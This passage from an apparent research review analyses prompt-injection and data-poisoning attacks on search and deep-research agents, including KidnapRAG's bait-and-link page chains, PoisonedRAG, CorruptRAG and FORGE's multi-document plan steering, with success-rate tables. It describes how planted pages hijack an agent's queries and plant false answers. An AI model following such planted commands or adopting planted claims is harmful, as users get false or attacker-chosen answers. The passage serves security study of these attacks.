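Ning and colleagues warn that this overlap doesn't prove influence. Pages on a topic share its vocabulary, and an agent may choose the same words unprompted. The logs also don't record what the agents read, and the researchers had to rerun the queries to recover the results. An invented name allows a clearer test. If a query contains a name that exists only on a planted page, the agent almost certainly took it from that page.

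The logs also suggest that agents seldom widen a narrow search, since only 9% of the moves between queries made the query broader. Mistakes can persist this way without an attacker. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes failures in which an agent settled on a wrong candidate early and kept it through later checks.

### Searching for something that doesn't exist

A false link to a real college, such as the University of Tulsa, limits the attacker to the founding years of real colleges. If the planted passage instead names a college that doesn't exist, the agent's next query contains the invented name. No genuine page is about that college, so the attacker's own pages can give any founding year.

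The invented name also makes the attacker's pages much easier to retrieve, because the attacker supplied the query's most distinctive words and owns every page that contains them. A retriever that compares vectors always returns its k nearest passages, so k pages about the invented college could fill the list. In the earlier formula, q is close to 1 at every lookup after the first.

The disadvantage is that the lie is easier to expose, because anyone who looks up the college elsewhere will find nothing. The agent may also return to the original question and find the real team page, so an attacker who wants to keep control has to prevent that.

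### Bait, links and a final command

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented topic unrelated to the user's question. The attacker first asks the system the target question and records which searches it runs, and can do this because several commercial services display them. The attacker can publish pages that the system's search engine will index, but cannot see the model, its instructions or the retriever.

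The attacker plants three kinds of pages. A bait page matches one of the observed searches, casts doubt on the question and directs the agent to search for an invented name. Link pages match that search, say the agent is on the right track and direct it to the next page. The last page tells the agent what to answer. The attacker has to write new bait pages for each question but can reuse the other pages because they deal only with the invented topic.

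One HotpotQA question asks whether Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya are both orchids. When older attacks planted a page that demanded or asserted the attacker's answer, an agent running Qwen2.5 32B recalled the original question and searched for Laeliocattleya. Under KidnapRAG, the bait claimed that Broughtonia wasn't a valid name and gave the agent something else to look up. The agent ran five searches on the invented subject and then gave the attacker's answer.

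### Success rates on four open models

Choi and colleagues tested the ReAct loop with Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested WebThinker, an agent designed for models that reason at length, with QwQ 32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each combination answered 100 questions from each of the three multi-hop datasets. The corpora ranged from 48,315 passages for MuSiQue to 5.2 million for HotpotQA.

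The researchers planted five baits for every search the attacker had observed, each beginning with the text of that search. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen text appeared in the agent's output. This text was the same harmful phrase for every question, and they withheld it from the paper. The table gives the success rate over all 100 questions, including those the agent would have answered incorrectly without the attack.

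| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5 32B | 39% | 66% | 54% |
| ReAct, Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 78% | 62% |
| WebThinker, QwQ 32B | 51% | 57% | 46% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 23% | 53% | 39% |

Correct answers became rarer too. On HotpotQA, Llama's share of correct answers fell from 75% to 20%, and DeepSeek's from 68% to 46%.

MuSiQue was the most vulnerable dataset for every model. It is also the hardest, with clean accuracy between 17% and 38%. An agent that has found little useful evidence may be easier to redirect, but the experiment did not test this.

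### Taking the documents away

Choi and colleagues removed each kind of page in turn, and also merged all three into a single page. The table shows the effect on HotpotQA success rates.

| Planted pages | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 39% | 64% | 51% |
| No bait | 21% | 18% | 9% |
| No links | 28% | 51% | 19% |
| No final page | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All three merged into one page | 12% | 19% | 6% |

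Without the bait, the agent has little reason to leave its original search, although the later pages evidently still reached some agents. The links mattered less for Llama than for QwQ. For Qwen2.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA they made no difference, and the success rate was 54% with or without them.

The zeros for the missing final page are expected, because no other page supplies the attacker's phrase. Qwen2.5 answered 68% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without an attack, 24% when the attacker left out the final page, and 20% under the full attack. Diversion alone caused nearly all of this drop, so an attacker who only wants the system to fail wouldn't need a final page. QwQ recovered much better, answering 61% correctly without the final page, compared with 71% with no attack.

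Merging the pages keeps their content but removes the sequence, and the attack's success rate against Qwen2.5 falls from 39% to 12%. Choi and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on changing the agent's direction in stages. A plausible reason is that an agent that reads the final command immediately still has the user's question in its recent context, whereas after several searches that context is mostly about the invented topic. The merged page may also be less convincing because it is longer and mixes several purposes. On MuSiQue, the merged page still succeeded on 41% of questions with Qwen2.5, compared with 66% for the full attack, so the importance of the sequence varies by dataset.

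The paper also tracks which action the model prefers as its reasoning proceeds. For a candidate action y, it computes

S(y) = (mean probability of the tokens in y) × exp(−mean entropy)

where entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each token. After the bait, the score for finishing with the correct answer fell or failed to recover, while the score for the attacker's action stayed high. But until the last step, the attacker's action in this calculation is the next planted search. The scores show that the agents were ready to continue along the chain, and say little about whether they were coming to believe the attacker's answer.

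### Why longer chains worked better

The attack worked more often with more links, although it would have worked less often if every step had the same independent chance of success. The table gives the average success rate across the four models for each number of links, calculated from the paper's results.

| Links between bait and final page | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
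| 0 | 25.3% | 43.5% | 34.8% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 28.5% | 38.8% | 35.5% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 39.8% | 61.5% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 42.8% | 60.8% | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 61.0% | 46.8% | 48.2% |

With no links, the agent has to obey two pages, the bait and the final one. Qwen2.5 did so on 28% of HotpotQA questions, or about 53% per page if it obeyed both at the same rate. With four links it has to obey six pages, yet the attack succeeded on 39% of questions, or about 85% per page under the same assumption. The links must therefore make the agent more likely to obey the pages that follow. Adding links also barely reduces the chance that the planted pages are retrieved, since no genuine page competes for the invented name.

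Almost all of the improvement comes from going from one link to two. This may have more to do with wording than length, because the one-link chain leaves out the page that opens every longer chain. The researchers wrote the links by hand and didn't test them in other orders.

The main success rates use the best of the five chain lengths for each model and dataset, chosen on the same 100 questions used for scoring. This slightly overstates the attack's success. The main results average 53%, compared with 51% when every chain has three links.

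### When the agent hides its searches

Because some services hide their intermediate searches, Choi and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not observe the agent's reasoning or queries, and reported results for WebThinker's two models. The average success rate over the three datasets fell from 45% to 31%. Individual results ranged from 23% to 38%, and DeepSeek's rate on HotpotQA stayed at 23%.

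The attack probably still works when the agent's reasoning is hidden, because only one search has to retrieve a planted passage. The first query usually resembles the user's question, and the attacker chooses the wording of the queries that follow. Hiding the reasoning should do more to hinder an attack that plants a false fact at a middle hop, because the agent writes that query itself.

### Commands and false evidence

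KidnapRAG mixes commands with false evidence, meaning untrue claims from which the agent draws its own conclusion. The claim that Broughtonia isn't a valid plant name is false evidence. The direction to run a particular search and the demand for a fixed phrase at the end are commands.

The success rates measure how often the agent follows planted instructions more than how often it accepts false claims, because no evidence could make a harmful phrase the answer to a question about orchids. The researchers also tried a database command as the target and saw similar results in most settings, but that text is just as unrelated to the questions. To make the agent answer 1894 to the Cowboys question, an attacker would need it to accept a plausible wrong fact, and the study doesn't show how well a chain of planted pages would do this.

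On Qwen2.5, a simpler command nearly matched KidnapRAG's chain. The command falsely states that the user's task is already complete, then gives its own instruction. It succeeded on 35% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 39% for KidnapRAG. This result appears in the paper's appendix but not in its main table. The gaps on the other two datasets were also five points or less. Choi and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage over the strongest older attack in nine of twelve settings, and the three exceptions are almost certainly the Qwen2.5 settings. The chain's advantage was much larger on the other three models, which largely ignored the simpler command.

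Planted commands may also lose more of their effect than false evidence as models reason more. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a system that searches only once, so there was no later query to steer. A planted command to ignore the other passages succeeded on 65% of questions with Qwen2.5 7B, but on only 32% with a similar-sized model distilled from a reasoning model. The success rate of PoisonedRAG, which plants a false account, fell only from 58% to 51%. The paper's own attack, a single document that imitates the model's style of reasoning toward a wrong answer, rose slightly from 72% to 74%. Only this attack was allowed to interact with the target model, for up to three rounds, so its lead over the others is weak evidence that it is the better method. The contrast between the two models is more useful, though it rests on one pair of small models.

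*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) compares two versions of its hidden page text, one that gives the agent commands and one that presents invented evidence in the third person. KidnapRAG does not make this comparison, because every version of its final page is a command.

Several other choices in the KidnapRAG experiments favor the attacker. The ReAct agents could write at most 100 tokens per step, which left them little room to question a new direction. The researchers changed WebThinker to read retrieved documents in full instead of truncating long ones as it normally does. WebThinker also appears to have received five results per search, so the five baits could have displaced every genuine passage. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so none is a frontier model of 2026.

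Choi and colleagues also assume that the search engine indexes the planted pages. They acknowledge that slow indexing, source filters and a site's low standing could prevent this on the open web. Because the name is invented, the later pages have no competition, but the bait still has to compete with genuine pages on the original topic.

### Plausible pages and follow-up searches

A real case suggests that indexing is not always a serious obstacle. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake reviews and rankings online. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several chatbots then recommended it. The case shows that pages about an invented product can reach live systems, but it does not show that they redirected a search, because users had asked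 for recommendations in general terms.

A reader who comes across an unfamiliar product might search for its name to check it. If an attacker invented the product, that search leads to more of the attacker's pages, so the text doesn't need to tell the reader to search. In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) built an attack called TRACE on this idea. For each shopping question, they invented a product and wrote a buying guide that links to a supposed official site, reviews, news reports, forum threads and social media posts. All the pages agree on the product's features and refer to one another.

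The experiment tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.6 27B in an agent that could run up to five searches and open up to five pages. The first search returned nine real Google results and one planted page, always in fifth place. If the agent searched for the product by name, it saw only planted pages. Any other follow-up search returned nine real results and one planted page.

The linked pages led the agents to recommend the invented product more often than single optimized pages did. They also made the agents more likely to open a planted page at the start and to follow its links to others. Their effect on follow-up searches was less consistent, varying with the model and with the attack used for comparison. The setup guaranteed a planted page in every list of results, so it measured the pages' influence after retrieval, not how often a real search engine would return them.

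Bi and colleagues also left commands out of their planted pages, and studied whether further searching helps an agent that has already accepted a false claim. They gave ten agents a corpus of 72,039 genuine pages and 770 planted pages about invented brands. They kept the false claim the same but varied its support, from a bare assertion to apparent corroboration by reports and user feedback. The agents became worse at recognizing the planted evidence as this support grew more elaborate. The researchers counted a check only if the agent opened new evidence from a page outside the attack. Prompts urging caution made the agents check more, but even these checks rarely led them to drop a claim they had adopted.

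*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes its own experiment, describes an attack called Breadcrumbing. The attacker adds one entry to the results of every search and coordinates these entries across the whole run, without choosing the agent's queries. This requires much more access than publishing web pages does, such as control of a search tool or an advertising slot. KidnapRAG also gives the agent a steady supply of planted pages, but does so by controlling its queries.

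Luo and colleagues tested steering without commands. Their attacker invents a measure for comparing the options in a research question, so that the agent judges them by the attacker's standard. In a sandbox, this made the attacker's option the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports, while command injection and ordinary page optimization with the same budget had almost no effect. The experiment comprised 3,520 runs. The result is the clearest sign here that plausible content can succeed where commands fail, but the experiment measured the report's recommendation, and a change there doesn't by itself show that the agent searched differently. *FORGE* (2026) measures the search step more directly by counting how many of a research agent's sub-questions follow the planted claims.

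## Whether multi-step retrieval amplifies or dilutes planted passages

KidnapRAG's longer chains of planted pages mostly worked better than its shorter ones, which suggests that extra searches are a weakness. KidnapRAG also argues, however, that agents are hard to poison by ordinary means, because an agent that reads a planted passage partway through a task can set it aside and keep searching. Both claims may be true, but they are hard to judge together because the experiments behind them vary different things. Some compare multi-hop questions with single-hop ones and let the system search only once. Others use only single-hop questions and compare one search with many. A few test agents on multi-hop questions but don't test a single-step system on the same questions.

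### Different questions, one search

In their benchmark of poisoning attacks, Zhang and colleagues ran black-box PoisonedRAG on five question sets, of which only HotpotQA is multi-hop. The system searched once, kept five passages and answered with GPT-4o-mini. The table covers 100 questions per set. The last two columns come from tests in which the researchers added a medium or large number of genuine texts containing the correct answer.

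| Question set | Correct, nothing planted | Attacker's answer | Attacker's answer, medium addition | Attacker's answer, large addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82% | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 92% | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO | 92% | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| BoolQ | 100% | 65% | 35% | 11% |
| SQuAD | 93% | 91% | 21% | 4% |

All seven targeted attacks in the benchmark did better on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, but the difference may not come from the number of hops. PoisonedRAG did just as well on MS-MARCO as on HotpotQA, and better still on SQuAD, whose questions ask about details in single Wikipedia paragraphs. Its success rate ranges from 62% to 91% across the single-hop datasets, a wider spread than the 19-point gap between HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

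Missing evidence can't explain much of the gap either. Planted passages took all five places in the results on HotpotQA and about 96% of them on Natural Questions. The model therefore read almost nothing genuine, so it hardly mattered whether the true evidence was in one page or two. The model had little besides its memory to contradict the attacker. GPT-4o-mini still answered 27% of the Natural Questions correctly, compared with 13% for HotpotQA and 8% for SQuAD. People ask many of the Natural Questions often, so the model has probably memorized more of the answers, whereas it has seldom seen the particular combination of facts in a HotpotQA question. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

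AuthChain's results suggest that a multi-hop question may still help the attacker when each genuine page retrieved holds only part of the answer. A system that looks up each hop separately should weaken that advantage, because it can find a genuine page that fully answers each sub-question.

### One search against many, on questions with no bridge

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared different systems on the same 921 questions from Natural Questions, with a corpus of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and GPT-5 mini in every role. The attacker planted one document per question. All the questions are single-hop, so there is no intermediate fact linking two hops for the attacker to falsify, and every search an agent runs is about the same fact.

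The single-step system read the ten best passages and answered. The agent could search repeatedly, reword its queries and open individual documents. A third system, called a recursive language model, received the full set of passages from every article represented in the 100 passages found by an initial search, typically about 2,600 passages. It wrote code to sort through them and called itself on portions of the text. In the fourth, MADAM-RAG, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then debated the answer.

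Korn planted two kinds of document, both giving the same wrong answer. The plain falsehood was a short encyclopedia-style passage, not written to rank highly. The crafted document followed CorruptRAG, the attack by Zhang and colleagues. It began with the user's question, to ensure retrieval, then acknowledged the true answer and dismissed it as out of date. An attack succeeded if the system gave the wrong answer and not the right one. The table counts only questions the system had answered correctly with nothing planted. For the plain falsehood, it also leaves out questions where the planted passage was missing from the results.

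| System | Correct, nothing planted | Plain falsehood succeeded | Crafted falsehood succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Search agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |

The plain falsehood misled the agent less than a third as often as it misled the single-step system, and the crafted one about half as often. Korn suggests that an agent compares sources as it goes, which works like an informal majority vote.

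Korn's figures suggest that later searches added little to the plain passage's success, even though each one was another chance to retrieve it. Korn counted the passage as retrieved if the agent's first search returned it, which happened on about 61.5% of questions. The falsehood succeeded on 14.9% of those questions, which accounts for about 9.2 points of its 9.4% success rate over all the questions that the agent had answered correctly beforehand. If later searches had often returned the passage and the agent had believed it, the attack should have succeeded on more of the remaining questions. The single-step system leaves a similarly small remainder, although it had no later searches. So either the agent's later searches rarely returned the passage, or the agent rarely believed it by then.

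Careful wording helped the attack about as much against the agent as against the single-step system. On questions where both systems had retrieved both kinds of passage, the crafted version raised the success rate by 32.2 points against the single-step system and 30.2 points against the agent. An agent that can reject a bare contradiction may still accept one that comes with a reason to distrust the other sources.

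Korn goes further and argues that the loop amplifies this kind of persuasion. Among the agent's wrong answers to the crafted passage, 63% repeated at least one of its characteristic phrases, compared with 34% for the single-step system. But the agent gave 270 wrong answers and the single-step system 668, so the phrases appeared in fewer of the agent's answers overall (about 170, compared with about 227), which weakens the argument. The agent also describes its searches as it answers, which gives it more room to repeat what it read.

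The recursive system's 24.4% is the lowest rate for the crafted falsehood, but it doesn't show the effect of repeated searching, because that system reads about 260 times as many passages as the others and reads them differently. Korn acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of outnumbering the planted passage from the effect of processing the text piece by piece. Because it read so widely, the recursive system encountered the plain falsehood on about 94.5% of questions, so the attack succeeded on 16.1% of the questions it could otherwise answer, compared with 9.4% for the agent. The debate result is weak evidence about debate in general, because this version often failed to settle on an answer even with nothing planted.

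The test favors a system that weighs sources. Korn kept only questions for which a search of the clean corpus returned a correct passage in the top ten, so correct evidence was easy to find. GPT-5 mini had probably also memorized many of the answers. The agent differs from the single-step system in its tools and instructions as well as in how often it may search. Its median answer took 11.0 seconds, against 6.4 for the single-step system, which suggests only a few additional steps.

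The attack tended to succeed in all four systems on questions with short answers (median 15 characters), while questions with longer, multi-part answers tended to resist it. Bridge entities in multi-hop chains are usually names, so most of them resemble the short, vulnerable answers.

### Searching again without a second opinion

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues had already covered several systems that can search more than once, although Korn describes the study as the first to test agentic retrieval against poisoning. The benchmark's results on Natural Questions show no consistent protection. The table shows the share of 100 questions on which each system gave the attacker's answer.

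| Attack | One search | IRCoT | RQRAG | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 60% | 70% | 11% |
| Planted instruction | 94% | 94% | 71% | 4% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent version | 88% | 87% | 73% | 12% |

IRCoT searches, drafts a response, and uses the draft to search again only if it doesn't yet contain an answer. A planted passage that supplies an answer ends the loop after one search, which would explain why IRCoT scores almost the same as the single-step system. Stopping at the first answer, whether or not it is correct, helps an attacker.

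RQRAG splits a question into sub-queries and tries to remove ambiguities. It gave the attacker's answer more often than the single-step system under PoisonedRAG and less often under the other two attacks. Splitting a single-hop question probably yields near-copies of it, which would retrieve the same planted passages. The eight-point rise under PoisonedRAG is weak evidence because it comes from only 100 questions.

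FLARE resists planted passages because it has the model answer from memory first and searches the corpus only when the model's confidence is low. Under PoisonedRAG, it answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the single-step system with no planted passages. This protection works only when the model can already answer correctly from memory.

The same benchmark's "multi-turn" test simulates a conversation, not an agent that searches repeatedly. A language model turned each target question into five turns between a user and an assistant, with the question asked in the last turn using pronouns in place of names. The system rewrote that turn as a self-contained query and searched once. With GPT-4o-mini, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% without the conversation to 44% with it, and CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 48%.

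The rewritten query matched the planted passages less well. PoisonedRAG's share of the retrieved passages dropped by about a third, from 96% to 65%, and its success rate fell by a little less. The planted instruction's success rate fell much further, from 94% to 17%, although it still held about half of the places in the results. A command written for the original question may not apply to a reworded one.

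This is useful evidence about queries the attacker can't predict, which planted passages face at the later hops of a chain. It suggests a larger loss for the attacker than the paraphrasing tests on InceptionRAG did, where the retriever returned the planted pair almost every time. But the rewriting may not account for all of the improvement. The model that wrote the conversation had the correct answer, and the system passed the whole conversation to the generator along with the search results, so earlier turns could have hinted at the answer.

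Zhang and colleagues also attacked an agent that reasons and searches in a loop, using 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning. PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer on 25% of questions with GPT-4o and 67% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, with five other models in between. The test can't support the researchers' conclusion that an agent's added complexity does not hinder attacks, because no single-step system answered the same questions. Ordinary mistakes also count as successes, since the only wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is the one the attacker wants. The attacker also had unusual power, because the planted entry's index vector was a copy of the target question's.

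### One-shot attacks on agents facing multi-hop questions

The best evidence on agents and multi-hop questions together comes from the baselines in the KidnapRAG experiments. Choi and colleagues gave several older attacks the same number of documents as their own, five per observed search, and began each document with the text of that search. The older attacks were meant to elicit the attacker's harmful phrase directly, without sending the agent elsewhere.

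The table shows averages over HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, calculated from the paper's figures. "Commands" is an attack that combines several kinds of planted instruction. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right answer.

| Model | Correct, no attack | Correct, commands | Correct, PoisonedRAG | Harmful phrase, commands | Harmful phrase, PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
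| Qwen2.5 32B | 53% | 23% | 31% | 38% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 37% | 39% | 2% | 4% |
| QwQ 32B | 50% | 49% | 35% | 2% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 48% | 49% | 33% | 0% | 6% |

PoisonedRAG rarely got models to produce the attacker's phrase, which appeared in about 5% of answers on average and at most 10% for any model and dataset. But it substantially lowered accuracy in all twelve settings, by an average of 17 percentage points. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5's share of correct answers fell from 68% to 44%, while the phrase appeared in only 8% of answers. At least 16 of the 24 lost points must therefore be wrong answers or refusals that the attacker didn't ask for.

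The low targeted rate of 5% also has little to do with agents, because the target here was a fixed harmful phrase, while PoisonedRAG's passages support a plausible wrong answer. The rate is therefore not comparable to the 81% that PoisonedRAG achieved against a single-step system on HotpotQA. The experiments don't show how often an agent would accept a wrong year or college from the same kind of passage.

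The two reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, help to explain the drop in accuracy. Commands barely affected them, but PoisonedRAG cut the accuracy of each by about 15 points, using the same number of documents opened with the same search text. If the planted documents had done harm only by pushing genuine passages off the list, the commands should have reduced accuracy just as much. More likely, these agents treated the commands as irrelevant, but a false account of the subject led them to answer incorrectly even when they didn't repeat its conclusion. This is an inference, because the two kinds of document may have ranked differently despite their shared opening.

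Planted commands did work in some settings. With Qwen2.5, the combined attack produced the harmful phrase on 46% of MuSiQue questions, and even a simple planted instruction did so on 31%. Multi-step retrieval does not by itself make a model resist instructions in the passages it reads.

PoisonedRAG also did better when the attacker could see the agent's searches. When Choi and colleagues hid the searches from the attacker, QwQ answered 73% of HotpotQA questions correctly under PoisonedRAG, about the same as its 71% with no attack. When the attacker could see the searches and write documents to match, QwQ answered 64% correctly. DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller difference on HotpotQA and almost none on 2WikiMultiHopQA (36% correct with the searches hidden, 35% with them visible). An attacker who can't see the searches can still damage answers, but the amount of damage depends on how closely the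 agent's queries follow the user's question.

None of these results required control of the retrieval loop. KidnapRAG, which does control it, produced the harmful phrase in about half of the answers, so agents seem to dilute mainly passages that contain a single demand and don't influence the next query. The 17-point loss of accuracy shows that even these passages are not fully diluted.

### Why more reading doesn't always help

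More searches help an agent to reject a falsehood only if they return evidence about the thing that is false. Suppose an agent is unsure whether the 1971 Cowboys played for Oklahoma State or for Tulsa. Bayes' rule gives the effect of reading another page on the odds:

new odds of Oklahoma State = old odds × P(page | Oklahoma State) / P(page | Tulsa)

The fraction compares how likely the agent would be to find that page if one college were the right answer with how likely it would be if the other were. A genuine page about the team's season is much more likely to turn up if the team belonged to Oklahoma State, so it raises the odds for Oklahoma State. Suppose a planted passage has moved the odds from even to ten to one in favor of Tulsa, and each independent genuine page about the team favors Oklahoma State by four to one. Two such pages make the odds 16 to 10 for Oklahoma State. These numbers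 are invented, and language models don't perform this calculation, but it shows what an ideal reader would gain from the genuine pages.

Suppose the agent has accepted Tulsa and searches for its founding year. Tulsa opened in 1894 whichever college the Cowboys played for, so a page that gives the date is equally likely in both cases. The fraction is therefore 1, and even ten such pages leave the odds unchanged. But a page that mentions Tulsa's own team, the Golden Hurricane, ought to make the agent suspicious.

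The number of searches an agent makes per fact may explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. In Korn's test, all the agent's searches concerned the one fact that the attacker had falsified, which is the best case for correction by further reading. A multi-hop question spreads the searches over several facts, so an agent that runs six searches has six chances to check the fact in a single-hop question but about two per fact in a three-hop chain. If it accepts a false bridge at the first hop, the remaining searches mostly concern the wrong entity.

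Seeing the attacker's own material repeatedly doesn't help the agent and can mislead it. Five planted pages by the same author count as one source, however many searches return them, but the agent may not know they share an author. Even independent pages rarely led Bi and colleagues' agents to drop a false claim.

### The missing experiment on hop count

None of these studies varies only the number of hops. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues changes the whole question set, and Korn uses single-hop questions throughout. Choi and colleagues vary the number of planted pages in their chain, which is a property of the attack, not the question.

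Their results across three datasets don't isolate the effect of hop count. Averaged over the four models, PoisonedRAG eliminated 22% of the correct answers on HotpotQA, 36% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 55% on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains. But MuSiQue also had a much smaller corpus and harder questions, and any question that prompted more searches retrieved more planted text.

MuSiQue's questions can be split into single hops, so they would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could plant one false passage about where Billy Giles died, then ask where he died, which country that place is in, and what currency people use there. The passage, corpus and model would stay the same as the chain grew. The researcher would count only items that the system answered correctly at every length with nothing planted, and would record both whether the system adopted the false place and whether its final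 answer changed. The agent would also need the same number of searches per hop at each length. With a fixed total, a longer chain would leave fewer searches for checking the false fact, and the experiment would again measure two things at once.

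## Steering the plan of a research agent

A deep research agent starts from a topic, such as the state of commercial nuclear fusion, and must decide which questions its report should answer. A planted page that changes this list of questions can redirect a whole branch of the research, whereas changing one follow-up query redirects only one search.

### From a topic to a list of questions

*FORGE* describes the workflow of gpt-researcher, a typical open-source agent. The agent runs a preliminary search on the user's topic, and a planning model reads the results and splits the topic into subtasks. If the topic is fusion power, the subtasks might cover the leading reactor designs, recent experiments, the companies involved and the likely cost of electricity. The agent searches for each subtask and writes a short sub-report on it. If the user wants more depth, the agent creates new subtasks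 from each sub-report and repeats the cycle. A language model then combines the sub-reports into one long report.

With q for the topic and D_0 for the results of the preliminary search, the plan is

subtasks = Planner(q, D_0)

A planted page in D_0 therefore helps to determine what the agent looks for next.

A multi-hop question determines the steps needed to answer it, so in the Cowboys question the University of Tulsa is simply a wrong bridge. An open topic has no single correct chain. A fusion report could reasonably concentrate on reactor designs, regulation or investment, and an extra subtask on an obscure approach isn't an error in itself. The extra subtask does harm by using up searches and pages, which leaves other questions unasked, and checking the facts in the finished report wouldn't reveal that those questions are missing.

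### Why an early page counts for more

Suppose an agent plans four subtasks, each with one initial search and two follow-ups, for twelve searches in all. If a planted page adds one of those subtasks to the plan, it steers the initial search and probably both follow-ups, a quarter of the total. If the agent finds the page during its last search, the page can affect only that search.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured how much an early difference in document ranking affects an agent's later searches. They gave a public agent, Open Deep Research, 36 tasks with evidence for and against a claim. The two runs in each pair had the same documents and began with the same query, and differed only in whether the supporting or the opposing documents ranked first. By the fourth search, the two runs issued different queries in 63.9% of the 108 pairs and had selected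 different sequences of documents in 75.0%. Some of the difference in queries may be ordinary variation in wording, and rewording a query doesn't always change what the agent is looking for.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about invented people and events. When the first search result supported the wrong answer instead of the right one, nine of the models gave the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more often. When the models received all the evidence in full and didn't have to search, document order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. This difference is partly because the searching agents had only three tool calls and could run out before reading the document that supported the right answer.

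Xiao and Yu ran a separate experiment that is closer to a test of planning. They gave agents a record of either ten steps along a dead end or an equally long series of irrelevant searches. Compared with the irrelevant searches, the dead-end record made seven models 3.6 to 17.4 points less likely to switch to a productive line of search, and Qwen3-Next 63.5 points less likely. One model showed no effect.

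### Five documents that argue toward one conclusion

The FORGE attack targets the agent's plan with documents that contain no commands. The attacker chooses a false or one-sided account of a topic and spreads the argument for it over up to five documents. Each document leads from an uncontroversial fact to one claim through plausible steps. Later documents present the earlier claims as established findings, and the last presents the attacker's conclusion as the one that all these claims support. Together, the documents look like independent sources that agree.

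If the preliminary search returns some of these documents, the planner may add a subtask that fits the attacker's account. The query for that subtask resembles the planted documents, so it retrieves more of them. In the fusion example, the false account was that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and an alternative called sonofusion was taking over. The agent added a subtask on sonofusion, and about 77% of its subtasks in that run fitted the false account.

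The main experiment used gpt-researcher with o4-mini as the planner, GPT-4o mini for searching and filtering, and GPT-4.1 for writing. It covered 25 topics, five in each of five categories, with a separate set of planted documents for each topic. For every subtask, the researchers added the planted documents to real web results, ranked them all by shared words and vector similarity, and kept only as many as the web search had returned. In a second setting, the attacker planted the documents in the agent's own document store, where there was no competing evidence.

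To score a report, a judge model extracts 30 claims from it and marks a claim as infected if it matches any claim in the planted documents. Each claim has a weight that depends on its type, from 4 for a checkable fact, through 5 for a recommendation, 6 for a comparison of quality and 7 for a cause, to 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic. The score, called PRISM, is

PRISM = (total weight of infected claims) / (total weight of all 30 claims)

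A report might contain 12 factual claims, 4 recommendations, 6 comparisons, 4 causal claims and 4 framing claims. Its PRISM would be 12% if five factual claims were infected, and 24% if four framing claims and one causal claim were infected.

The table shows the average score over the 25 topics, calculated from the paper's category averages.

| Planted documents per topic | Competing with web results | In the agent's own store |
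|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 15.8% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| 4 | 24.7% | 24.9% |
| 5 | 26.4% | 28.0% |

Part of the rise may come from the scoring. The judge takes ten claims from each planted document, so a report has 50 claims to match when there are five documents and only ten when there is one. The paper gives 0% for reports with no attack but leaves their scores for separate claim types blank, which suggests the 0% is true by definition. Because the planted documents start from accepted facts, a report with no attack could still match a few of their claims. Scoring such reports against the same 50 claims would show how many.

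With five documents competing against web results, the attack did best on forecasts of trends (35.1%) and factual surveys (33.5%), and worst on comparisons of methods (14.2%). The researchers suggest that comparisons are hard to redirect because their structure is fixed. This is plausible, but each average is based on five topics.

### Removing the links and swapping the plans

The researchers compared versions of the attack on ten of the topics to see which parts of the design matter. The last three columns show, for each type of claim, the share of the report's claims that matched the planted documents.

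| Planted documents | PRISM | Factual | Causal | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 23.0% | 11.2% | 42.8% | 28.2% |
| AuthChain | 18.8% | 5.8% | 21.2% | 33.2% |
| Varied documents, no reasoning or links | 20.6% | 21.2% | 17.8% | 33.7% |
| Varied documents with reasoning in each | 27.9% | 37.8% | 29.9% | 28.4% |
| Full FORGE, with links between documents | 38.5% | 37.7% | 44.5% | 49.5% |

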